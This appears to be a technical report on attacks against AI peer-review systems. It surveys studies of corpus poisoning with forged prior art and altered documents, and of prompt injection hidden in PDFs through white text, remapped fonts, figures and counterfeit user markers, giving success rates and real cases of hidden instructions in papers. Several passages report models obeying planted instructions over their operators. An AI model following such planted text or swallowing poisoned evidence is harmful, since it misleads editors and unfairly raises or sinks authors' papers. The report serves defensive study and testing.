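| Planted page that repeats the paper's title and keywords | 0.93 | Yes | No direct effect, because it makes no claim |
| Planted abstract that describes the same method, dated a year earlier | 0.84 | Yes | The contribution looks already published |
| Genuine survey of acoustic fault detection | 0.81 | Yes | Background |
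| Genuine paper on gearbox vibration | 0.78 | Yes | A fair comparison |
| Genuine paper on sound recordings of pumps | 0.74 | No, though it ranked third before the planting | None |
| Genuine paper on turbine maintenance records | 0.71 | No, though it ranked fourth before the planting | None |
| Planted critique of the method in another field's vocabulary | 0.62 | No | None, because the model never reads it |

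Only the planted abstract meets both conditions. The page of keywords still does some harm because it takes the place of a genuine paper.

Zou and colleagues tested their attack on three public question sets, which draw on collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per set, they chose a wrong answer and added five short texts to the collection. Part of each text matched the question, and the rest supported the wrong answer. The system retrieved five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, it gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. With GPT-4, the figures were between 92% and 97%. These models are now outdated, but later attacks still require that the planted text be retrieved and that it lead the model to the attacker's answer.

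In tests of incomplete attacks on Natural Questions, the set with 2.7 million texts, five texts that contained only the question filled all five places in the list, but the system gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Texts that contained only the false claim, without the part that matched the question, took an average of 2.4 places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the false claims on their own reached the list almost every time and always succeeded. A document that is plainly about the right subject may therefore need no special wording to be retrieved.

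We can learn little from the high success rates about whether the models preferred false evidence to true evidence. The retriever returned five texts, the same number as were planted, and on Natural Questions about 96% of the returned texts were planted ones, so the model had almost nothing else to read. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more texts than they had planted, the results included genuine documents and the success rate fell.

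### From five documents to one

Planting five documents for every question takes a lot of work, and a cluster of similar texts is easier to notice. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore allowed the attacker only one document per question. They also examined 50 Natural Questions queries with no attack and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts were relevant. A single planted document may therefore have to outweigh only one or two that support the right answer.

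CorruptRAG plants a document that calls the correct answer out of date. The genuine documents then look like examples of the old view, which gives the model a reason to discount them. Across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 48% to 83% for PoisonedRAG when it was limited to one planted document. Retrieving more genuine text had weakened PoisonedRAG, but it gave little protection against a planted document that explained away the disagreement. CorruptRAG did about as well with 30 retrieved documents as with five.

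*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that expands the idea into a story. The planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, recounts invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several institutions. On four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions.

Those figures have unusually large caveats. For Natural Questions, the searchable collection contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so almost half of it was planted. The lowest success rates, 61% to 63%, came from the question set with the largest collection, which had 9,139 genuine passages. Each result also comes from a single run. In a later test with nominally the same model, retriever and settings, ToxicRAG scored 71% on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main results. That 17-point gap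 is larger than any lead ToxicRAG had over the next best attack, so the evidence that it outperforms earlier attacks is weak, though the evidence that a coherent story can mislead small models is better.

Before they answer, some newer systems check whether retrieved documents contradict one another or what the model learned in training. Such a system can detect a document that flatly denies an established fact. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the contradiction by keeping the established facts and adding an invented later event that changes the answer. To mislead a system about who runs a company, for example, the planted document would report a recent change of leadership and leave the history intact.

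The study tested one planted document per question on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In plain systems that pass the retrieved text directly to the model, the PURPOSE attack succeeded on 59% to 84% of questions with GPT-5.2 and on 76% to 93% with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Against systems that resolve conflicts, it was the best of four attacks in 35 of 45 combinations of model, question set and method. Even so, it succeeded on only 8% to 23% of questions when GPT-5.2 ran inside AstuteRAG, which has the model write out its existing knowledge and reconcile it with the documents. With Llama, the range was 69% to 77%. The two models answered similar shares of the questions correctly without an attack, so they probably differ less in their existing knowledge than in how they weigh it against a new document.

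The same experiments make it possible to separate the two conditions. If an attack almost never succeeds without retrieval, then approximately

P(success) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(success | retrieved)

where the last term is the chance of success once the document is in the context. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2 in a plain system, and the final column divides the success rate by the retrieval rate. AuthChain, one of the rival attacks, builds a chain of supporting evidence and adds signs of authority. PARADOX, another, infers what a search tool prefers from the documents it has returned.

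| Attack | Planted document among the top 5 | Attack succeeded | Success once retrieved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 52% | 53% |
| AuthChain | 73% | 42% | 58% |
| PARADOX | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| PURPOSE | 83% | 82% | 99% |

The search found PoisonedRAG's documents most easily, while PURPOSE's were the hardest for the model to resist. The last column is only a rough guide, because an attack can occasionally seem to succeed even when the search missed its document. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, PURPOSE succeeded on 76% of questions, although the search returned its document for only 73%. An answer also counted as a success if it presented the true and false answers as equally plausible.

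When Wang and colleagues added the components of PURPOSE one at a time, explicit references to authoritative sources increased its success only modestly. Most of the gain came from making the document consistent with known facts and closely relevant to the question. A forged paper from an unknown group may therefore be nearly as persuasive to a model as one that names a famous laboratory, provided that its contents fit the facts and the question.

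Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable because they depend on the whole set-up, including the model, the corpus, the retriever and the definition of success. CorruptRAG had success rates of 84% to 98% in the study that introduced it, but Lu and colleagues measured 28% to 77% when they tested its two variants on small models with different collections and a different way of judging success.

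### From answers to verdicts

A reviewer who judges novelty is in effect checking the claim that nobody has done the work before. Automated fact-checking therefore resembles review more than question answering does. A fact-checking system takes a claim, retrieves evidence, decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, and explains the decision.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, attacked systems of this kind on four sets of claims, about general knowledge, science, climate and health. From each set they took 100 claims, half of which the system had judged supported and half refuted when it read only genuine evidence. The attack, also called ADMIT, tried to reverse each verdict with one to five planted passages. The attacker could not see the system, so the attacker gathered evidence that the system would probably find and tested draft passages on a substitute fact-checker.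 The passages were readable misinformation and contained no instructions to the model. A change from "supported" to "not enough information" did not count as a success.

ADMIT succeeded 86% of the time on average, with roughly one planted passage per million in the collection. That average seems to come from tests with five planted passages and only five places for retrieved passages, so the planted ones could displace all the genuine evidence, as in the PoisonedRAG experiment. The tests with ten places are more informative because five genuine passages remained. In those tests, the planted passages reversed about 80% of verdicts by open models, 67% by reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) and 65% by commercial models.

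When fewer passages are planted, genuine evidence outnumbers them. The results below are for scientific claims, with GPT-4o as the fact-checker and ten passages retrieved.

| Planted passages per claim | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 82% |

One planted passage reversed nearly half of the verdicts, even alongside up to nine genuine passages, and four more planted passages raised that share by only 34 percentage points. Verdicts on health claims were harder to reverse. One planted passage reversed 21% of GPT-4o's verdicts on those claims, and five reversed 59%.

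Wu and colleagues found that, for some claims, a model gave the attacker's verdict but expressed doubt in its explanation about the quality of the evidence. A review system that keeps only a score would lose this warning. Their test also left out the publisher and date of each passage, which a real fact-checker could use to decide what to trust. A planted passage cost about one cent to produce, so any real expense would come from getting it into a trusted collection.

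Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, have the same weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 638 claims, each with three documents. They replaced none, one, two or all three with poisoned versions and kept everything else the same. They tested both models with four fact-checking methods, from a single direct judgement to systems that split a claim into parts or argue both sides. The verdict had to be one of six labels, ranging from true to false and including "uncertain".

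The published percentages of correct verdicts average 51% across the two models and four methods when there are no poisoned documents.

| Type of poisoned document | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, misleading passage | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Passage written for an opposing verdict | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Genuine document with key facts altered | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Text with an instruction to the model | 41% | 33% | 15% |

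One genuine document with altered details did about as much damage as two invented passages. Wang and colleagues attribute this method's strength to the altered document keeping the original's style and apparent source while a name, quantity or relation changes. False content also did more damage on average than instructions to the model, so a system that ignores every embedded instruction would still be vulnerable to the more damaging kind of attack.

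Each poisoned document in GPE replaced a genuine one, so the fall in accuracy combines the effect of a false claim with the effect of lost evidence. An extra condition that removed a document without replacing it would have separated the two. Even without poison, no method got more than 54% of labels exactly right. When GPT-5.4 used the method that argues both sides, one altered document cut its exact accuracy from 52% to 9%, but a score that gave credit for nearby labels fell only from 83 to 61 out of 100, because many verdicts had shifted partway rather than reversed. Planted literature might similarly shift a review from "clearly new" to "somewhat incremental", which a reader would find much harder to recognise as an attack than an absurd claim.

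### What an attacker could plant in the literature

The evidence differs a good deal between the kinds of scholarly content an attacker might plant.

| Planted content | Likely effect on the review | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False prior art | The contribution looks already published | Tested on automated novelty checkers with copies of the submission; only argued for forged papers |
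| Invented baselines | The paper seems to omit or lose to a strong competitor | Only argued |
| Slanted account of the field | The topic seems more or less worthwhile | Tested on AI reviewers, with the text placed directly in the prompt |
| Manufactured agreement | A false claim looks established | Tested on a similar task |
| Crowding out | Real prior work or competitors go missing | Tested on a similar task, but only together with false content |

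#### False prior art

In the fact-checking experiments, attackers had to overcome genuine evidence that contradicted their claims. A forged earlier publication rarely faces such evidence, because researchers don't publish papers to report that something has not been done, such as detecting gearbox faults from sound. The forgery only adds an item to the record, much as a PURPOSE document adds an event. A model can't rely on its memory either if the supposed publication is more recent than its training data.

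However, a system can check whether a forged paper has a venue, a date before the submission, and authors with a publication history, none of which a passage about a company's leadership needs. In Liu and Zhai's tests, OpenNovelty usually still found prior work after they had scattered a paper's claims over other documents, so a forger would probably not need to copy the submission word for word. It is still unknown whether a model would accept a different paper that only vaguely claims the same idea, and this would matter more to an operator than the result for exact copies.

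#### Invented baselines

A baseline is an existing method that authors compare their own against. Suppose the gearbox paper reports 93% accuracy on a public dataset, and a planted abstract reports 96% for a method that nobody ever ran. A reviewing system could then conclude that the paper falls short of the state of the art, as well as noting that it omits the method. The authors could object, but they couldn't run a comparison because the method has no code.

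None of the experiments here planted an invented result and then measured its effect on a review. The closest evidence is GPE's finding on altered documents. A real method with a false performance figure might be more dangerous than a wholly invented method, since searches for its name and authors would find real material. Someone would discover the false figure only by comparing it with the original paper.

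#### Slanted accounts of a field

This is the only type that researchers have tested on models reviewing and scoring whole papers, in the field-summary experiment. That experiment measured changes in score, so its results can't be compared with success rates of 48% or 82%, which count reversed verdicts. A planted survey could also combine slant with a specific falsehood, by describing a line of work as exhausted and citing an invented negative result as the reason.

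#### Manufactured agreement

Several documents that repeat a claim can make it look established. The rise from 48% to 82% in the ADMIT results fits that explanation, but adding planted passages also left room for fewer genuine ones, so the results don't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of lost evidence.

It seems to matter whether agreement comes from separate documents or is only claimed within one. Lu and colleagues varied the number of institutions claimed as support in a ToxicRAG document from 5 to 25, and the success rate changed little. These were single runs, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. The result suggests that a reviewing system should count independent sources and ignore how many authorities a single source cites. But independence is hard to establish, because one person can write three preprints under three names.

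#### Crowding out genuine evidence

An attacker can crowd an inconvenient earlier paper out of the list with harmless documents on the same subject, none of which needs to contain a false statement. If the earlier paper is ninth in a list of ten, two documents that rank above it are enough, but if it is first, the attacker needs ten. Crowding out is harder when a system runs several searches, because the attacker has to push the earlier paper out of every list of results.

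The question-answering results make the mechanism plausible. PoisonedRAG did best when its texts could fill the whole list, and Zhang and colleagues found few relevant documents in ordinary lists of five. But in those attacks, and in GPE, the documents that filled the list also carried false content, so the effect of harmless filler on a novelty judgement is an inference. An operator could measure it quite easily by removing a known earlier paper from a private copy of the corpus and checking whether the reviewer still questions the submission's novelty.

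### How far the results carry over to peer review

Attacks on question-answering systems, such as PoisonedRAG and its successors, start from a known question and usually make part of the planted text match it closely. An AI reviewer writes its own queries from the paper, so retrieval is less certain, though perhaps only slightly. In the ADMIT experiments, the planted passages normally began with search queries related to the claim. When Wu and colleagues left these out, the passages still reached the top five results 90% to 97% of the time for scientific claims and 41% to 74% of the time for health claims, depending on the retriever.

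The attacker's access to the corpus is a more serious limit. In these experiments the attacker could add text directly to the collection, and the retrievers ranked it by its wording. A reviewing system that searches Semantic Scholar or accepts only papers from selected conferences first filters by source. A planted passage that would rank second in an open collection has no effect if its source is excluded. This limit is weaker for systems that search the whole web or accept preprints, and it does not protect against a document that enters a trusted collection by the normal route.

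The attacks also had narrow targets. A question such as who played a part in a film has one correct answer, which a short false statement can replace. A review covers novelty, but also the method, experiments and writing, for which most of the evidence is in the paper itself. One false document might change a paragraph of the review without changing its recommendation. An 80% success rate in fact-checking therefore does not mean that an attacker could overturn 80% of reviews. The comparison fits best for a component that judges novelty, especially if the reviewing model receives its verdict without the documents behind it.

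Peer review may in one respect be easier to attack than the question answering tested in these experiments. The questions concern fairly well-known facts, and models could answer many of them without retrieval. GPT-5.2's low failure rate in AstuteRAG probably depended on this knowledge, because AstuteRAG uses it to check the retrieved documents. This safeguard is likely to be weakest when a model reviews research newer than its training data, because it then relies most on search and has little knowledge to check the results against.

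Attackers may also find specialised subjects difficult. PURPOSE takes its background facts from a public language model, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may work less well on subjects that such models cover poorly. ADMIT finds genuine evidence through ordinary web search, which may also need adapting for specialised fields. This is only modest reassurance for peer review, because a competing researcher already knows the subject and could supply the missing facts by hand.

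An operator who runs the paired test with a private copy of the corpus can also record which stages the planted document passes. Multiplying the pass rates gives the chance that the document affects the review, provided each rate is counted only among runs that passed the previous stage. Suppose the search returns the document in 80% of runs, the summary keeps its false claim in 60% of those, and the reviewer acts on the claim in 50% of the runs that remain. The document then affects 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of reviews. The separate rates are more useful than the total because they show where the system is exposed. The total would also be 24% if the search returned the document in only 24% of runs but the summary always kept the claim and the reviewer always acted on it. An attacker who learned to rank higher in that system's search could affect far more reviews.

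## Instructions hidden in papers and retrieved pages

Most of the planted documents described so far gave the model false information. An attacker can also tell the model what to conclude by placing an instruction in material it will read while working for someone else, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In peer review, the material is usually the submitted PDF, where authors can hide the instruction from human readers. In experiments, such instructions have raised some AI reviewers' scores by as much as three points out of ten and left others almost unchanged.

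A planted instruction gives the model a conclusion without the reason that planted evidence would supply. For the paper on gearbox faults, planted evidence might be an abstract that reports the same method a year earlier, whereas a planted instruction would tell any AI model reading the page to call the method unoriginal. An ideal reviewer would ignore all instructions in papers and web pages, because it doesn't need them to do its job. It can't ignore all evidence, because its job is to weigh evidence. Instructions are also easier to write, since the attacker doesn't need to know the subject and can put the same sentence in every paper.

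### Why a model can take text for a command

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Special markers show which parts come from the operator, the user or a document, and developers train models to give these parts different authority. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a document, but nothing in the design stops a sentence in a paper from influencing the output in the way a sentence in the operator's prompt does. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) attributes this weakness to the transformer architecture, which does not let a model reliably tell instructions from data.

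Their experiments show that making an instruction appear to come from the user can greatly strengthen some attacks, though not all attacks need it. They hid text that asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to leave a trace in its review by using certain look-alike letters. With counterfeit markers that made the request look like part of the user's message, the model complied in 90% of reviews of one paper and 95% of another. Without the markers, the rates fell to 0% and 5%. A different planted text, which distracted the model from reviewing by simulating a personal emergency, still worked at least 80% of the time without the markers.

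### What the software reads and a person doesn't

A PDF stores each character's code, font, size, colour and position, and a viewer uses all of these to draw the page. Many text extractors keep only the codes, so white letters on a white background and letters too small to read come out as ordinary text.

Changing the font is harder to spot. A font contains a table that links each character code to a shape, and an attacker can alter the table so that the codes of an instruction display as something harmless, such as a copyright notice. A person sees only the notice, in a normal size and colour, even when zooming in, but a text extractor reads the character codes and recovers the instruction. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) both used this method in their experiments.

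Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested which tools pick up white and tiny text. ChatGPT's web service, the PyMuPDF library and Mistral's document reader all picked it up when given the PDF itself. Google's Gemini web service did not, and neither did Mistral's reader when given images of the pages. An image contains only what the page displays, so reading from images should also protect against altered fonts, although Keuper didn't test that.

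Page images are a partial remedy, because character recognition makes mistakes, especially in papers with many formulas, and software may still be able to read very faint text. Deleting white text has a similar gap. Collu and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a colour that is almost white. Their hidden instructions also got through ChatPDF, a service with its own PDF parser. If a system gives the model both the PDF and a text conversion, as the AAAI-26 system did, hidden text can reach the model through either one.

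### How far the instructions move a review

Keuper ran the largest test of whether models follow instructions that reach them. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 in three conditions: with no added text, with text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and with text that condemned it and asked for low scores. The table gives the share of papers that each model rated borderline accept or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings to 43% of the papers. The table omits three models that hardly responded to the added text, which are discussed below.

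| Model | No instruction | Favourable instruction | Unfavourable instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |

The headline acceptance rates of up to 100% mean little without the baseline rates in the first column. Mistral Medium already accepted 99% of papers, so a favourable instruction could add only one point. According to Keuper's abstract, "many models" accept more than 95% of papers without any manipulation, but in the results only two of the ten did. Two more reached 94%. Only GPT-5-mini had a baseline low enough to allow a large increase, and its acceptance rate rose by 46 points.

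The unfavourable instruction is more informative because nearly every model in the table started with an acceptance rate high enough to drop substantially. Five of them went from accepting at least half of the papers to accepting none. Authors would not sabotage their own submissions, but a rival who controlled a page that the reviewer retrieved might want to lower a paper's chances this way.

The three remaining models, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, accepted between 5% and 17% of papers whatever the instruction. More than half of their ratings were values that the ICLR form doesn't allow, most often a 4, so they had trouble following the operator's instructions too. An operator should not take these results as evidence that the models are secure.

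Keuper put the added text in the prompt, just before the extracted paper, rather than in the PDF. The main experiment therefore tests whether models follow the instruction, but not whether it survives extraction. The text may also have carried more authority there than it would have inside a paper.

Collu and colleagues hid instructions in PDFs and uploaded the files through the web services that a hurried reviewer would use. They had GPT-4o review 26 papers that ICLR had rejected, using four different review requests ten times each per paper. The average score without a hidden instruction was 7.93 out of 10, already generous for rejected papers. One hidden instruction raised it to 9.79 and another to 9.01.

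Their results for other systems are based on two papers. With the stronger instruction, the score from OpenAI's o3 rose from 6.40 to 9.39, a larger increase than GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 7.23 to 7.78 with the same instruction and to 8.19 with the other one. Because of usage limits, they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 only with the distraction that prevents a review. It worked in all 40 attempts, but they did not test whether planted text could raise Claude's scores.

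#### One model, three studies

GPT-5-mini appears in three of the studies, and each gives a different impression of how vulnerable it is.

| Study | Position of the instruction | Request | Result for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | In the prompt, ahead of the paper | High scores and emphasis on strengths | Share rated borderline accept or better rose from 54% to 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues | In the PDF, disguised by its font | A positive review | Average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21 |
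| Zhu and colleagues | In the PDF, disguised by its font | A score of ten | 30% of papers got a ten; none had before |
| Li and colleagues | In the PDF, disguised by its font | A positive review | 7% to 8% of papers below 8 reached 8 or more |

The results disagree partly because the measures differ. A rise from 5 to 6 turns a rejection into an acceptance in Keuper's count but does not count in the last row, which requires an 8. The position and wording of the hidden instructions also differ. The two results from Zhu and colleagues are the easiest to compare because the researchers and review instructions are the same, and they suggest that a specific request has more effect than a general appeal for praise. With another specific request, to list a single weakness, GPT-5-mini again complied 30% of the time. The older GPT-4o-mini gave nearly 57% of papers a ten and listed a single weakness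 for up to 81%.

The hidden general appeal changed scores less than an operator's ordinary choices can. When Zhu and colleagues openly told GPT-5-mini to act as the most critical member of a programme committee, the share of ICLR papers it gave an 8 fell from 50% to 7%. The published shares imply that the average score dropped by about one point, nearly three times the rise that the hidden appeal produced. Rewriting the review instructions may therefore change scores more than a crude attack does, so an operator needs to repeat any security test afterwards.

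#### Whether newer models resist better

Li and colleagues offer the best comparison across model generations. They had twelve models review 898 papers from three conferences, with and without one general instruction at the start of the PDF. They then counted how many of the papers that a model had scored below 8 without the instruction received 8 or more with it.

| Model | Version date | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
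|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 53% | 58% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 69% | 71% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
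| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 44% | 46% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 68% | 47% | 25% |

OpenAI's models became more resistant with each release, while Google's did not improve over almost a year. The newer Qwen model is no better than the older one, but it is far smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress. A recent release date therefore doesn't guarantee resistance. Most of the models are the small, cheap versions in their families, so an operator who uses a larger one has to test it separately.

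These percentages need two adjustments before anyone uses them to rank suppliers. The first is for generous models, which leave few papers below 8 for the instruction to raise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only about 14% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, or roughly 40 papers. If the rest kept their scores, the instruction raised the share of papers at 8 or above from 86% to 95%, which sounds much less dramatic than 63%. The second is for strict models, whose scores can rise and still fall short of 8. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of the same papers below 8. With the instruction, about 7% of those got a higher score, but under 1% reached 8.

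The results also need to be adjusted for chance. Li and colleagues compare one review without the instruction to one with it, and they acknowledge that commercial models can give slightly different results on repeated runs. They selected papers with low first scores, which are more likely to rise than fall on a second run even without the instruction. GPT-5.4's score rose for 7% to 13% of papers, and some or all of those increases could be ordinary variation. The same is true of the decrease in negative remarks they found in about a third of GPT-5.4's reviews. A second run without the instruction, as in the paired test, would show how much of the change is due to chance.

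GPT-4o-mini's results also fall from 92% at ICLR 2023 to 26% at ICLR 2025, even though the rating scale and instruction are the same. Whatever the cause, a test on one year's papers may not predict results on the next year's.

#### Position, repetition and the text of the review

The studies disagree about how much the position and repetition of a hidden instruction matter. For GPT-5-mini, Zhu and colleagues found that position made little difference, with 62.7% of papers getting an 8 when the instruction was on the first page, 61.1% on the last and 59.2% in the middle. For Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues found that the end of the paper was clearly the most effective position, with 87% of low-scoring papers reaching 8. Repeating a general instruction made no consistent difference in either study. But when Collu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mention an irrelevant theorem, putting the request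 on every page instead of one raised compliance from 5% to 80% for one paper and from 65% to 88% for another. These results give little support to a defence that checks only the first page or looks only for repeated phrases.

A hidden instruction can raise a paper's score while leaving the review's content largely intact. Zhu and colleagues report that after the general instruction, GPT-5-mini's reviews covered almost the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as before. A score that doesn't match the review's criticisms is therefore worth a second look. But more specific instructions can also suppress the criticisms, and then the review may look consistent.

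### Instructions in figures

Many AI reviewers now read figures as well as text, which gives an attacker another place to hide instructions. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaperGuard, a benchmark for testing attacks through both. It contains 1,136 papers from ICLR and F1000Research, a publishing platform that covers many sciences.

PaperGuard includes two kinds of attack. The first inserts readable instructions, drawn at random from twelve versions, at the beginning or end of the text, or adds a figure that contains instructions. The attacker needs no access to the model. The second uses a computer to optimise small changes against a model whose internal parameters are available. In a figure, these changes can be too slight for a person to notice, and they contain no words for a filter to find. In text, they produce a string that makes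 the model less critical without an explicit instruction.

The readable instructions succeeded up to 80% of the time against commercial models. Optimised changes to figures raised scores by up to 14.11 points, summed across eight ratings, such as originality and clarity, each on a ten-point scale. That is an average of about 1.8 points per rating. The 80% and 14.11 points are both maxima, so they describe the worst case rather than a typical review.

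An author submitting to a closed commercial system can't optimise an attack against it directly. Zhao and colleagues present the optimised attacks as an upper limit on vulnerability and as a way to study whether changes computed on an open model also work on other models. The formal description of the text attack adds the instruction to the review prompt, although the threat model lets an attacker alter only the paper. If the experiments followed the formula, the instruction carried more authority than an author could give it. The benchmark includes a detector that compares passages and figures with known attacks.

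### Rewriting the paper instead

Authors can also seek a better AI review by improving the paper's presentation, without hiding anything or addressing the model. Defences against hidden instructions don't help here, because inspecting the file will find nothing wrong. Journals ask authors to write well, so it would be odd to screen for good presentation.

The evidence on which changes to a paper raise its AI review scores is uneven. In the field-summary study's rewording test, bolder claims did not raise scores, and more cautious ones lowered them. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to a paper's text distorted AI assessments. Polished prose may affect an AI reviewer less than a human one. Li and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested criticised clarity less often than human reviewers did, and several put more weight on reproducibility. An author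 who adds implementation details to get a better AI review still improves the paper.

### Recorded attempts

Hidden instructions to AI reviewers came to public attention in mid-2025. Jones (2026), in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, recalls 17 arXiv preprints from 14 institutions that contained them. The Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, in *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, reports that *Nature* confirmed at least 18. Most of the papers were in computer science. One contained 186 words of instructions in the space after a full stop, including a request to describe any weaknesses as trivial and easy to fix. The practice apparently spread after an Nvidia researcher suggested it on social media in November 2024.

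Neither count shows how common the practice is. According to Collu and colleagues, the preprints were found by searching for stock phrases, so the searches would have missed anyone who used other words. When the researchers disguised the key words in one of their own instructions, GPT-4o still complied 79% of the time, down from 93%.

Hidden instructions have since appeared in the published literature. In October 2026, the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article with an instruction to praise it in the data availability statement, in tiny white type. A marketing professor pointed out the instruction on LinkedIn, and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, announced the article's retraction in November. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed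 adding the instruction to the revised manuscript. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case, in which Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint, in minute letters exactly the same colour as the graph behind them. The journal version does not contain the text.

These cases prove intent, at least where the authors have admitted it, but they don't show that an instruction changed a decision. That could happen only if a reviewer gave the file to a model, the software extracted the hidden text, the model followed the instruction, and the editor relied on the result. The public accounts of the retracted article don't establish any of these steps. If the instruction was only in the revised manuscript, it also came too late to affect the first round of reviews.

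The early attempts may have been ineffective. Collu and colleagues put five instructions from the 2025 preprints into two papers and found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's scores. The scores had room to rise, because the team's own instructions brought them close to 10 with the same model. But the finding covers only one model and two papers. Li and colleagues used very similar wording and raised most of the low-scoring papers to 8 or above with every Gemini model they tested. The instructions in a single preprint could therefore have worked on some reviewers' chatbots but not others.

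Models obey hidden text in real reviewing. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 planted instructions of their own in submissions and identified hundreds of reviewers who had misused AI. Those instructions asked for a telltale phrase, which is easier to get from a model than a better score.

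### When the instruction is in a retrieved page

All of these peer-review experiments put the instruction in the submission or directly in the prompt, not in a document that the reviewer had to find by searching, so their success rates don't transfer to retrieved documents. The underlying weakness still applies there. Zhu and colleagues list retrieved data among the places where an attacker can hide instructions, and in the GPE fact-checking experiments, instructions inside evidence documents lowered accuracy, though on average less than false content did.

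Hiding instructions in a retrieved page is in some ways harder than hiding them in the paper. The page has to rank in the search, so it needs enough genuine content on the subject. The model may also have learned to give search results less authority than a file its user has uploaded. In a system like ScholarPeer, the model that writes the review reads only another model's summary of the search results, which would probably leave out an instruction about the final score.

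When one model summarizes material for the reviewing model, an attacker who knows this can aim instructions at the summarizing model. If that model obeyed an instruction to describe a certain method as long established, the summary would contain a false sentence. That sentence would look like evidence rather than an instruction, so a filter placed just before the reviewing stage would have nothing to catch. Whether current systems fail in this way is an open question for each operator to test.

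Planting instructions in a retrieved page is easier in other ways. Concealment matters less, because people rarely open the pages that an AI reviewer retrieves. The attacker can leave their name off the page, whereas an author who hides text in a submission risks a retraction. One page can affect every paper whose search returns it. The attacker can also target other people's work, so Keuper's unfavourable instruction, which reduced five models' acceptances to zero, is more relevant here than in a submission.

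An operator can check this route by planting a harmless instruction in the private copy of the corpus from the paired test. The instruction asks for an unusual phrase, and the operator then checks the logs for that phrase in the search results, the summary and the review. If the phrase reaches the review, instructions from strangers can affect the system's output. If it doesn't, the result is only mildly reassuring, because a system can ignore one request and follow another. When Collu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it used look-alike letters in 78% of reviews when asked to, but mentioned their irrelevant theorem in only 35%. The test therefore needs several differently worded requests, including at least one for a change of score.

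## Choosing and recording the sources a reviewer may use

An operator can keep some planted material away from an AI reviewer by limiting where the reviewer may search. Such limits exclude whole classes of documents, such as ordinary web pages, and have fairly few drawbacks. But they are based on a document's origin and date, so they don't exclude a false paper from a permitted source. The operator has to decide which sources and dates to admit, which identifiers to require, and what to store about each document.

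### Open web, scholarly index or closed collection

| Permitted sources | Entry points closed | Entry points left open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | None | Web pages, preprints, database records | None in coverage |
| Scholarly index with preprints | Ordinary web pages | Preprints, database records | Loses software documentation, technical blogs and some theses |
| Scholarly index, published papers only | Web pages, preprints | Weak or fraudulent journals, database records | Misses the newest work |
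| Closed collection | Everything outsiders add after the operator freezes it | Anything already in it; the people who select and update it | Upkeep, and gaps in coverage |

None of these choices protects the submitted file or the example reviews in the prompt, which don't come through search.

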